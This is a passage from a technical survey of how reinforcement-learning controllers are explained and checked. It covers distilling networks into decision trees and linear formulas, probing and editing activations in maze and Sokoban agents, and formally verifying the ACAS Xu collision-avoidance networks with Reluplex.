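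VIPER's weight is only a rough measure of how much a mistake matters, because it uses the worst action rather than the mistake a tree is likely to make. Suppose the water-plant data contain 9,900 quiet steps and 100 steps in which an intruder is about to corrupt a tank. In a quiet step, the worst action is resetting everything, with a loss of 12. In an attack, the worst action is doing nothing, with a supposed loss of 100. The attacks then have 10,000 of the total weight of 128,800, so their share of the training set rises from 1% to about 8%. It would rise much further if the full reset were not on the list of actions. Grushin and colleagues' importance score has the same weakness.

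Networks trained with policy gradients usually have no action values, so Bastani and colleagues use ln π(a|s) in place of Q(s,a). This substitution relies on the entropy formula, which a PPO network may be far from satisfying. A state can then get a large weight because the network was trained heavily on it, even if little depends on the choice of action. An engineer with a simulator could get more reliable weights from forced-action rollouts.

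Weighting can make trees much smaller. On a version of Pong that provides positions and speeds instead of images, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score of 21, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

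### Short programs and formulas

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. One of their examples controls a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
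- don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The program takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53 for pushing left, −0.08 for not pushing and 0.60 for pushing right, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both cases, the program pushes in the direction the car is already moving.

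Kohler and colleagues compared the readability of different kinds of policy by rewriting them as plain Python with no loops or array operations. They used the time each program took to compute one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and its size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole program.

Running time and file size can rank controllers differently for readability. A Pong tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, each giving one rule. If the tree is well balanced, a person can follow any one decision in about nine tests, but few people would read all 385 rules. Trees were more readable than small neural networks when measured by running time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. These results fit earlier studies of human readers, but both measures are only proxies for what a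 person understands.

No type of policy was best for every task. The best compromise between readability and score was a small network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for Pong. None of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions.

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) presents SILVER, a method that distills a controller with two actions into a single linear formula. SILVER computes each input's Shapley contribution in each state and sorts the states into groups with similar contributions, one for each action. It then finds states about halfway between the groups, where the network should be close to switching actions, and fits the formula to them.

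For a PPO network that balances a pole on a cart, the result was

f = −0.193x − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, θ is the pole's angle and ω is how fast the angle is changing. The surrogate pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the pole is leaning and falling to the right, f tends to be negative, so the cart moves right to get back under it. This surrogate, and those of two other networks, got the maximum score of 500 in ten test episodes.

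For a PPO network on the car-in-the-valley task, Li and colleagues give the formula f = 0.35x − v − 0.3 and report that it outperformed the network. In the standard version of the task, x never exceeds 0.6 and v is never below −0.07, so f is at most −0.02 and the car would always push right, which can't get it up the hill. Either the formula contains a misprint or it applies to rescaled inputs. A reader can find the problem with one line of arithmetic, which is impossible with a neural network.

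With more than two actions, a state can lie near several groups at once, and its position doesn't show which action the network would take. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs the network on each of these boundary states and records its action. It uses one boundary state for each pair of actions, so its surrogates learn from only 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18.

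### Whose probabilities does ReShap explain?

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) drop boundary states and fit the surrogate to all the states the network visits. They still compute Shapley values, but only to describe which inputs matter. One of their surrogates is logistic regression, which computes a logit for each action from a weighted sum of the inputs and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax.

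In one Ms. Pac-Man state, the surrogate's main logits are 4.89 for action 6, 3.84 for action 0, 3.29 for action 8 and −12.02 for action 7. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.65, 0.23, 0.13 and almost zero. Qian, Guo and Zhao prompt a language model to show this calculation, name the winning action and summarize the choice in a few sentences. The explanation attributes the remaining probability on actions 0 and 8 to "a genuinely competitive state."

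Reading the surrogate explains its own probabilities, not the original network's, because it is trained only on the action the network took in each state. Suppose the network always takes its most probable action, and it gives action 6 a probability of 0.51 in a group of similar states. Every label for those states is then action 6, so the surrogate's probability for action 6 approaches 1.

A surrogate can also give its top action a much lower probability than the network does. The network might give its top action a probability of 0.99 in every state, but choose that action using a detail that the surrogate's formulas can't capture. If action 6 is the network's top action in 65% of a group of states that the surrogate can't distinguish, the surrogate gives it a probability of about 0.65 in all of them. The remaining 0.35 reflects the surrogate's inability to predict the network's choice.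 Some of ReShap's surrogates imitate Q-learning networks, which don't have action probabilities.

The language model's explanations of decision trees have the same problem. In one leaf, the network had chosen the same action in 99.7% of the recorded states, and the language model described this as the agent's "high-certainty scenario." The percentage only shows how well the leaf sorts the network's choices, not how certain the network was of each one.

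For the surrogate to imitate the network's probabilities, an engineer should fit it to all of them, using the same cross-entropy objective as for imitating people, but with the network as the demonstrator. Even then, the surrogate only estimates them.

The ReShap trees are also less readable than they look. The published trees have at most three levels of tests, but the reported scores come from the full trees. In the Atari games, the inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that another network extracts from the screen, so a reader learns very little from a rule such as "feature 13 is above 0.81". The lunar lander's inputs are quantities such as speed and angle, which people can understand.

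### Continuous actions and language models as judges

Many robot controllers output a force or a speed rather than an action from a list. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) distills such controllers into rules. The method divides the states into regions, fits a linear formula for the action in each, and merges neighboring regions when one formula works for both. The boundaries can depend on several inputs at once, so the method usually needs fewer regions than a tree that tests one input at a time. On a continuous version of the car task, two rules with a total size of 16, counting conditions and coefficients, performed as well as the network.

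Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to rate the rules' readability from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, without showing them how well the rules performed. ORCAID's average rating was higher than ordinary trees' in seven of nine control tasks and slightly lower in the other two. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether people would give similar ratings. A high readability rating, like a fluent explanation, isn't evidence that a surrogate matches its network.

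### How to judge a surrogate

Researchers usually start by measuring fidelity as top-action agreement, the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. Agreement can be high even if the surrogate fails in every state where a mistake is serious. In the water-plant data above, a surrogate that always does nothing agrees with the network in all 9,900 quiet steps and none of the 100 attacks, so its agreement is 99%. If each missed attack carries a penalty of 100, its penalties total 10,000. Another surrogate might respond correctly to every attack but unnecessarily reset a host in 500 quiet steps. Its agreement is lower, at 95%, but with a penalty of 2 per reset, its total is only 1,000.

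Real surrogates show the same mismatch between agreement and performance. On the lunar lander, ReShap's tree agreed with a Q-learning network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. In Qian, Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9% agreement but scored poorly, while one for Road Runner had 54.7% agreement and outperformed the network. A surrogate that nearly doubles the network's return may be worth deploying, but it is a questionable explanation of the network.

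The result also depends on where the states come from. An analyst should measure agreement both in states the network reaches and in states the surrogate reaches when it is in control. If the surrogate has an independent 1% chance of disagreeing at each step, it will complete only 37% of 100-step episodes without a disagreement. Each disagreement can lead to states that were absent from the network's recordings. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a smaller average error in the action did not always mean a higher return, because small deviations can accumulate.

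Agreement on the top action doesn't show whether the rest of the ranking matches. Suppose a surrogate copies the defender in the first section's table but swaps the probabilities of resetting host 1 (0.34) and resetting everything (0.03). Its top action is still right, but three of the six pairs of actions are in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ is zero. If this surrogate samples its actions, it will reset the whole plant about a third of the time in this state.

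Running the surrogate shows how its mistakes affect return, but a good average can hide a rare failure. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which got a perfect score in 50 test runs. They then used formal verification, which covers every allowed starting position, and found that the paddle could oscillate and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, so distillation had introduced the failure.

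Analysts should therefore deliberately collect rare dangerous states and report agreement on them separately. A random sample of 1,000 steps from the water plant would contain only about ten attacks. For each disagreement, the analyst should also estimate how much harm the surrogate's action would cause, because a slightly early reset is very different from no reset.

Finally, even perfect agreement in every recorded state doesn't show that the surrogate acts for the same reasons as the network. A tree that tests only the distance on the road signs would perfectly imitate Beechey and colleagues' car A, which uses only the arrow. The tree would therefore give the wrong explanation of the car's actions. To check for this, an analyst can change the arrow and the distance separately and compare how the car and the tree respond.

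### Keep the network or deploy the surrogate?

If the surrogate runs the plant, its rules cause each action, so nobody has to wonder whether it matches a hidden network. People can also repair it directly. Bastani and colleagues removed the failure in simplified Pong by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action near the edge, then verified that the repaired tree never lost.

The loss of performance varies. In the table below, the first two rows come from Bastani and colleagues, and the rest come from ReShap's surrogates of PPO networks.

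| Task | Surrogate | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Tree with 769 nodes | 100% |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | Tree with 9,757 nodes | 96% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Logistic regression | 74% |
| Road Runner | Tree | 103% |
| Lunar lander | Tree | 82% |
| Lunar lander | Logistic regression | 99% |

The type of surrogate matters as much as the task. ReShap also includes linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. On the lunar lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so this method treats the main engine as halfway between left and right. The lander crashed, and its return was −258% of the network's.

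A surrogate with high scores can still be hard to read. A tree with 9,757 nodes is nearly as hard to check by eye as a network. Deploying a surrogate is easiest to justify when the inputs have clear meanings, the surrogate is small and any loss of return is acceptable. At the water plant, a distilled tree would also have to do better than Le and Stadler's hand-written threshold rule, which people can already read.

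Engineers may want to keep the network because it may perform much better than the surrogate, as in Seaquest, and because distillation can add new failures. The surrogate can then run alongside the network as an explanation. When the two choose different actions, the display should withhold the surrogate's explanation, because it would justify an action the network isn't taking. When they agree, the explanation is still a hypothesis about why the network chose that action, which the engineer can test by changing the inputs.

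A surrogate can also help improve the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of ORCAID's rules, so that a response to one situation also applied to its mirror image, and let the mirrored rules override the network. This raised the half-cheetah's return by up to 2.9%, which showed that the network had been handling some situations worse than their mirror images.

Engineers who want to deploy a readable controller can train it on the task instead of only having it imitate the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the network poorly also performs poorly as a controller, and it proposes a way to learn a tree for the task itself. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest continuing to train the distilled rules in the environment. Both approaches reward the readable controller for doing the task well, so it doesn't have to reproduce the network's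 mistakes.

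## Examining the network's internal computation

A surrogate can copy a network's actions without copying the steps that produce them. To find those steps, researchers study the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute between the input and the logits.

### Different computations behind the same probabilities

Suppose part of a defender's network has to compute |d|, where d is the traffic at one host minus the traffic at another. Many networks use units that leave a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, a function written ReLU. One network could compute ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) and another 2 ReLU(d) − d. Both equal |d| for every d, so if the networks are otherwise the same, their action probabilities match in every situation and no behavioral test can distinguish them. But if an analyst switches off the ReLU(d) unit when d is 3, the first network computes 0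 instead of 3, and the second computes −3.

Trained networks may also behave alike only in the situations they usually encounter. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks, differing only in random seed, to imitate the same optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. Using a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, they found that 82 networks behaved identically and always completed five jobs.

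Gross and colleagues then ranked the taxi's ten inputs by how strongly small changes in each affected a network's output. They list only 21 of the 82 networks as sharing a ranking with another, and those 21 had nine rankings among them. Many of the differences were small, such as whether fuel ranked second or third. The rankings also cover states the taxi never reaches in five jobs, where the networks may choose different actions.

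Several explanations of how a network works can all fit it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible part. Many different parts could do the whole task alone, and each part had several consistent interpretations. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly when Méloux and colleagues changed its internal values. They suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behavior or lets people control it, even if other explanations do too.

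### Reading activations and changing them

The KTH agents that work from raw packet counts might compute an estimate of the intruder's progress internally. An analyst could look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. They would run the defending agent in the simulator, record its activations g and whether the intruder controls host 1, and fit weights w so that the score w·g is high when the intruder controls that host.

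If the probe works on new data, the activations contain information about the intruder. But the raw packet counts do too, so the analyst should train a second probe on them for comparison. Even if the first probe is much better, the defender may not use the information it detects.

Suppose the probe scores the activations g as w·g, and the rest of the network computes the log-ratio of the probability of resetting the host to the probability of waiting as u·g. Adding 2w to g raises the probe's score by 2(w·w) and the log-ratio by 2(u·w). If w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the log-ratio doesn't change, however accurate the probe is. If u = (0.5, 1) instead, the log-ratio rises by 1, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

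In an intervention, analysts change a network's activations, for example by setting them to zero or copying them from another run, to see whether the action probabilities change. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies agents that carry a memory from step to step and usually take about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Starting an agent with the whole memory state from a solved run cut this to about 50 steps. Scrambling a few directions in that memory that the analysis had identified as important raised the number back to about 250.

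As with blanking out inputs, an analyst should compare the effect of an intervention with that of a random change of the same size.

### A maze agent with a movable target

The team that moved the coin in CoinRun also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict its choice without examining the network's internals. In about 5,000 mazes, three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

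A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The most probable action at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

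Next, Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but this worked less well when the target was far from the agent's usual route to the corner. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the chosen square. In small mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

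Mini and colleagues say these channels represent a goal. The channels could equally encode an estimate of where the cheese is, in which case editing them is like showing the agent a different maze. Some of the results fit this reading better. Subtracting the activations that the cheese normally adds often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, while adding them a second time didn't make the agent seek cheese more. Hausman's distinction between beliefs and preferences therefore matters inside a network too, because redirecting an agent doesn't show which of the two an edit has changed.

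### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several studies examine a type of network called DRC, which has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move. It learns from rewards and has no built-in game model or search procedure. Even so, it solves more puzzles when it gets extra computing time before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

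In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for the agent's plan. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. A probe received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe that received the raw contents of the square. Adding the activations of the surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each prediction at the square it concerns.

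Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed after running into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate. Early in training, the agent began to benefit from extra time only as it developed these predictions.

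To test whether the agent uses the routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

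| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked fairly often, and their success varied widely. The 56.2% in the first row is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem without that comparison.

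These puzzles were made for the experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested their own DRC network on hard puzzles from a standard collection. They changed the activations h by the smallest amount that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) p/‖p‖²

where p is the probe's weight vector. The table compares how well each probe predicted with how often editing its direction changed the agent's action as intended. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false predictions, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

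| What the probe predicts | F1 | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions works. Although the probe for the next box predicted better than the probe for the agent's direction, using it to edit activations had less effect. But a failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because Taufeeque and colleagues changed activations only at the current square, and activations elsewhere could still conflict with the edit.

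Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a puzzle, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the circle changes nothing on the board. The agent's plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait instead of circling, it then made the same moves it had made after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of puzzles. An explanation based only on the board could not account for the circling, which apparently gives the network more time to compute.

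### From probes to individual connections

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They inspected the network's 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that carry parts of a planned route. For example, high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Erasing the 59 channels' memory of the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels' memory reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen route channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

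Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels just before the output worked 99.7% of the time, but this is weaker evidence about planning because those channels contain little more than the next action.

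The network's weights show how it builds a route. Some connections extend a route by one square in the same direction, and weaker ones extend it around a corner. Walls add negative values, which spread back along a dead-end route and erase it. If there are two possible routes for a box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

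Researchers still dispute whether this counts as search. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no internal estimate of how good each plan was, and tentatively concluded that the network doesn't compare several plans and choose the best. The 2025 study likens the route activations to action values, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network takes the route with the strongest activation. But the activations don't account for the cost of each step, so they are not estimates of return. Even a network that plans can therefore choose between actions using scores that differ from the objective.

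### Neurons that are active together

Reading individual channels takes a lot of work. In their study of co-activation graphs, published in January 2025, Gross and Spieker instead summarize how a whole network responds to a chosen set of states:

1. Choose a property to check, such as "the taxi completes two jobs with probability 1".
2. Have a model checker follow the policy through every state it can reach, verify the property and keep the relevant states.
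3. Run the network on each of these states and record every neuron's activation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the activations of each pair of neurons. In the graph, each neuron is a point and each correlation is the strength of a link.
5. Compare this graph with one for another property or another group of states.

PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, gives a neuron a high score if it has strong links to other high-scoring neurons. Another algorithm sorts the neurons into communities, with stronger links within each community than between communities.

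Gross and Spieker compared 12 states for a taxi completing one job with 206 states for two jobs. The highest-ranked neuron was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two, but the communities (groups of neurons) overlapped by about 97%. Gross and Spieker also split the 206 states into 22 critical ones, where the highest and lowest action values differed by at least 100, and 184 others. The communities for these two sets overlapped by about 93%. In a simulated cleaning robot, comparing two other properties gave a 95% overlap and the same ranking of inputs. The network therefore seems to use largely the same groups of neurons in these situations.

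Gross and Spieker also tested the ranking of inputs by cutting the connections from the top-ranked ones, and the results supported the ranking. For two jobs, the top inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Cutting them reduced the probability of completing both jobs from 1 to 0.25, which is what guessing among four destinations would give. Cutting the top inputs for one job reduced the probability of completing it to zero. Cutting low-ranked inputs would provide a useful comparison.

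This check doesn't show that the communities have separate functions. Two neurons can be perfectly correlated because both respond to the fuel level, even if neither affects the other. Small sets of states also produce strong correlations by chance. With 12 independent states, about one in 20 pairs of unrelated neurons would have a correlation stronger than ±0.58. The model checker guarantees that the taxi completes its jobs, but it doesn't verify the interpretation of the graph.

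*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a network's visible modules can be misleading about how it selects actions. The study trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and encouraged them to form a central controller, two intermediate modules and two action modules. The policy depended on direct connections from the controller to the actions, although the clearly visible modules suggested a route through the intermediate ones. When the experimenters cut the direct connections, performance fell to about the level of random play. The intermediate modules affected how strongly the controller drove the actions, but they could not implement the policy on their own.

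### Robots and other physical systems

Recent work applies similar methods to robots and vehicles. A neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It converts each set of activations into a longer list of features, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses 2,048 features, at most 64 of them active at once, to look for patterns that accompany success or failure in 500 robot runs. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study driving models.

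With this method, researchers don't have to choose every concept in advance the way Bush and colleagues did, but they still have to work out what the features mean. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates a game agent's features against human-defined concepts, such as the shape and bucket the agent selects. Features also need the same causal test as probes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies this test by holding a feature at a high value while the robot's model runs.

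*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tests two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, by keeping the scene fixed and changing the object in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. It uses probes to check whether the activations encode which object was requested. As the title suggests, a robot's network can contain this information without using it to control the movement.

An engineer can sometimes learn enough without looking inside the network. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* also tests its compressed-air controller by holding the pressure fixed, varying the forecast demand and plotting the resulting compressor settings. The curves were physically plausible. This kind of test is much easier than reverse-engineering the network, but it covers only the input combinations that someone thought to try.

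### Predicting behavior in untested states

The main hope for safety is that people could use an account of a network's internal computation to anticipate failures in situations nobody has tested. Gross and colleagues showed why this would be valuable. They took five of the taxi networks that behaved identically for five jobs and calculated the probability that each would complete a longer series of jobs.

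| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

The networks ranked their inputs differently, but Gross and colleagues didn't show that the rankings could have predicted which network would fail first. They left that question to future work.

The Sokoban research provides better evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the agent's mechanism that it takes whichever of two routes connects first, although it usually takes the shorter one and so appears to prefer short routes. They wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter. Knowing the mechanism let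 the researchers correctly predict a choice that ordinary behavior would not have suggested, although they had to create the situation artificially.

The account also helped explain a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 puzzles and could not solve zigzag puzzles larger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that the route activations faded with distance, so they multiplied the weights that maintain these activations by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags of up to 25 × 25 without retraining. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic. Researchers already knew about the failure, so this is evidence that internal analysis can help diagnose and repair a controller, but not that it can give advance warning.

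Four other training runs produced similar route channels and connections. This is encouraging, but all used the same architecture and game, and the automated search looked for structures already found in the first network. Even in that network, which has only about 1.3 million parameters, 21 channels remain unlabeled. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes the plan, which is the kind of change a safety engineer would need to predict.

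For the water plant, a more realistic aim is to find out why a known mistake happens. Suppose a defender that uses raw packet counts leaves a compromised host alone. If a probe detects the intruder in the activations, the information has reached the network, and the engineer can change the activations to raise the probe's score and see whether a reset becomes more probable. If the probe finds nothing, the engineer can train another on the packet counts to learn whether the network lost the information or never received it. Training these probes requires knowing where the intruder was, which is easy in Le and Stadler's simulator but much harder in a working plant.

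## Safety evidence for learned controllers in critical systems

Explanations and probes can help an engineer find out why a controller makes a mistake. But before anyone trusts a controller with an aircraft, a power grid or a chemical plant, engineers have to show that dangerous mistakes are impossible or acceptably rare. They first have to state precisely what must never happen and under which conditions. Their evidence then has to cover every situation that meets those conditions, including ones nobody has recorded, and they need a plan for situations that don't.

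Many of these statements are about how the network ranks its actions. For example, "carry on as you are" must never rank first when another aircraft is close and approaching. Engineers can sometimes prove such a statement without knowing why the network ranks its actions as it does.

### Five advisories for an unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft is nearby, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the system computes an action value for each advisory and issues the one with the highest. A wrong advisory could turn the aircraft toward the other aircraft.

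Early versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu stored their results in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. It receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

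These networks rank actions by estimated value, as a Q-learning controller does, and use no softmax or sampling. Small errors can therefore change the order. Suppose the action with the lowest score is chosen, and the correct scores are 10.0 for strong left and 10.3 for clear of conflict. If the network estimates 10.2 and 10.1, each estimate is off by only 0.2, but the aircraft flies straight on instead of turning left.

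*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explores saving memory without a network, by storing the table as a diagram of yes-or-no tests. Engineers who choose a network must handle inputs that fall between the table's entries.

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had ended in a collision, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate would be about 3/1,500,000, or two in a million, provided the simulated encounters resembled real ones. That is useful evidence, but Katz and colleagues point out that it can't rule out a wrong advisory between the tested inputs.

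### Proving that an action never comes first

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft. In that situation, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score. The property defines the situation exactly:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
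- Its heading is nearly opposite to the aircraft's own.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

To prove the property, a solver searches this region for a counterexample, an input where clear of conflict has the lowest score of the five advisories or ties for the lowest. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every point in the region.

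The limits on the inputs and the comparisons between scores are all linear. The only nonlinear parts of the network are its 300 ReLU units. Once the solver sets each unit as either active (passing its input on) or inactive (giving zero), the whole problem is linear, and the standard simplex algorithm can solve it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the solver can't try them all.

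A network with one ReLU unit and two advisories is enough to show the method. Let x be an input between −1 and 2, and let the score of clear of conflict minus the score of strong left be

m = 2 ReLU(x) − x + 0.5

"Clear of conflict" never comes first if m is always positive. A quick estimate bounds each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 4 and the second between −2 and 1, so m lies between −1.5 and 5.5. Because this range includes negative values, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If the unit is active, m = x + 0.5, which is at least 0.5 because x is not negative. If the unit is inactive, m = −x + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5 because x is not positive. The property therefore holds in both cases.

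If the constant is −0.5 instead of 0.5, then m = x − 0.5 in the active case, and the solver finds a counterexample at x = 0.2, where m = −0.3. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, temporarily lets some values violate the ReLU rule and repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit could have. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest without further splits.

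Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove the head-on property for all 42 networks on which they tested it, in just under eight hours in total. They left out three networks that apply when no turn advisory is in force and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Other properties failed. One was that a network should choose only weak left or clear of conflict if the previous advisory was weak left and the vertical separation is large. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network chose a different advisory, which also differed from the one in the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

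Another property requires that clear of conflict never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. This property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the failure was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample proves that a network breaks the stated rule, but people still have to decide whether to change the network or the rule.

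The same method can show whether sensor errors could change a ranking. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to see whether changing each by up to a given amount could alter the top advisory. For one input, no change of up to 0.025 altered it, but some change of up to 0.05 did. Checking a larger range of changes takes longer. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

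### What the guarantee leaves out

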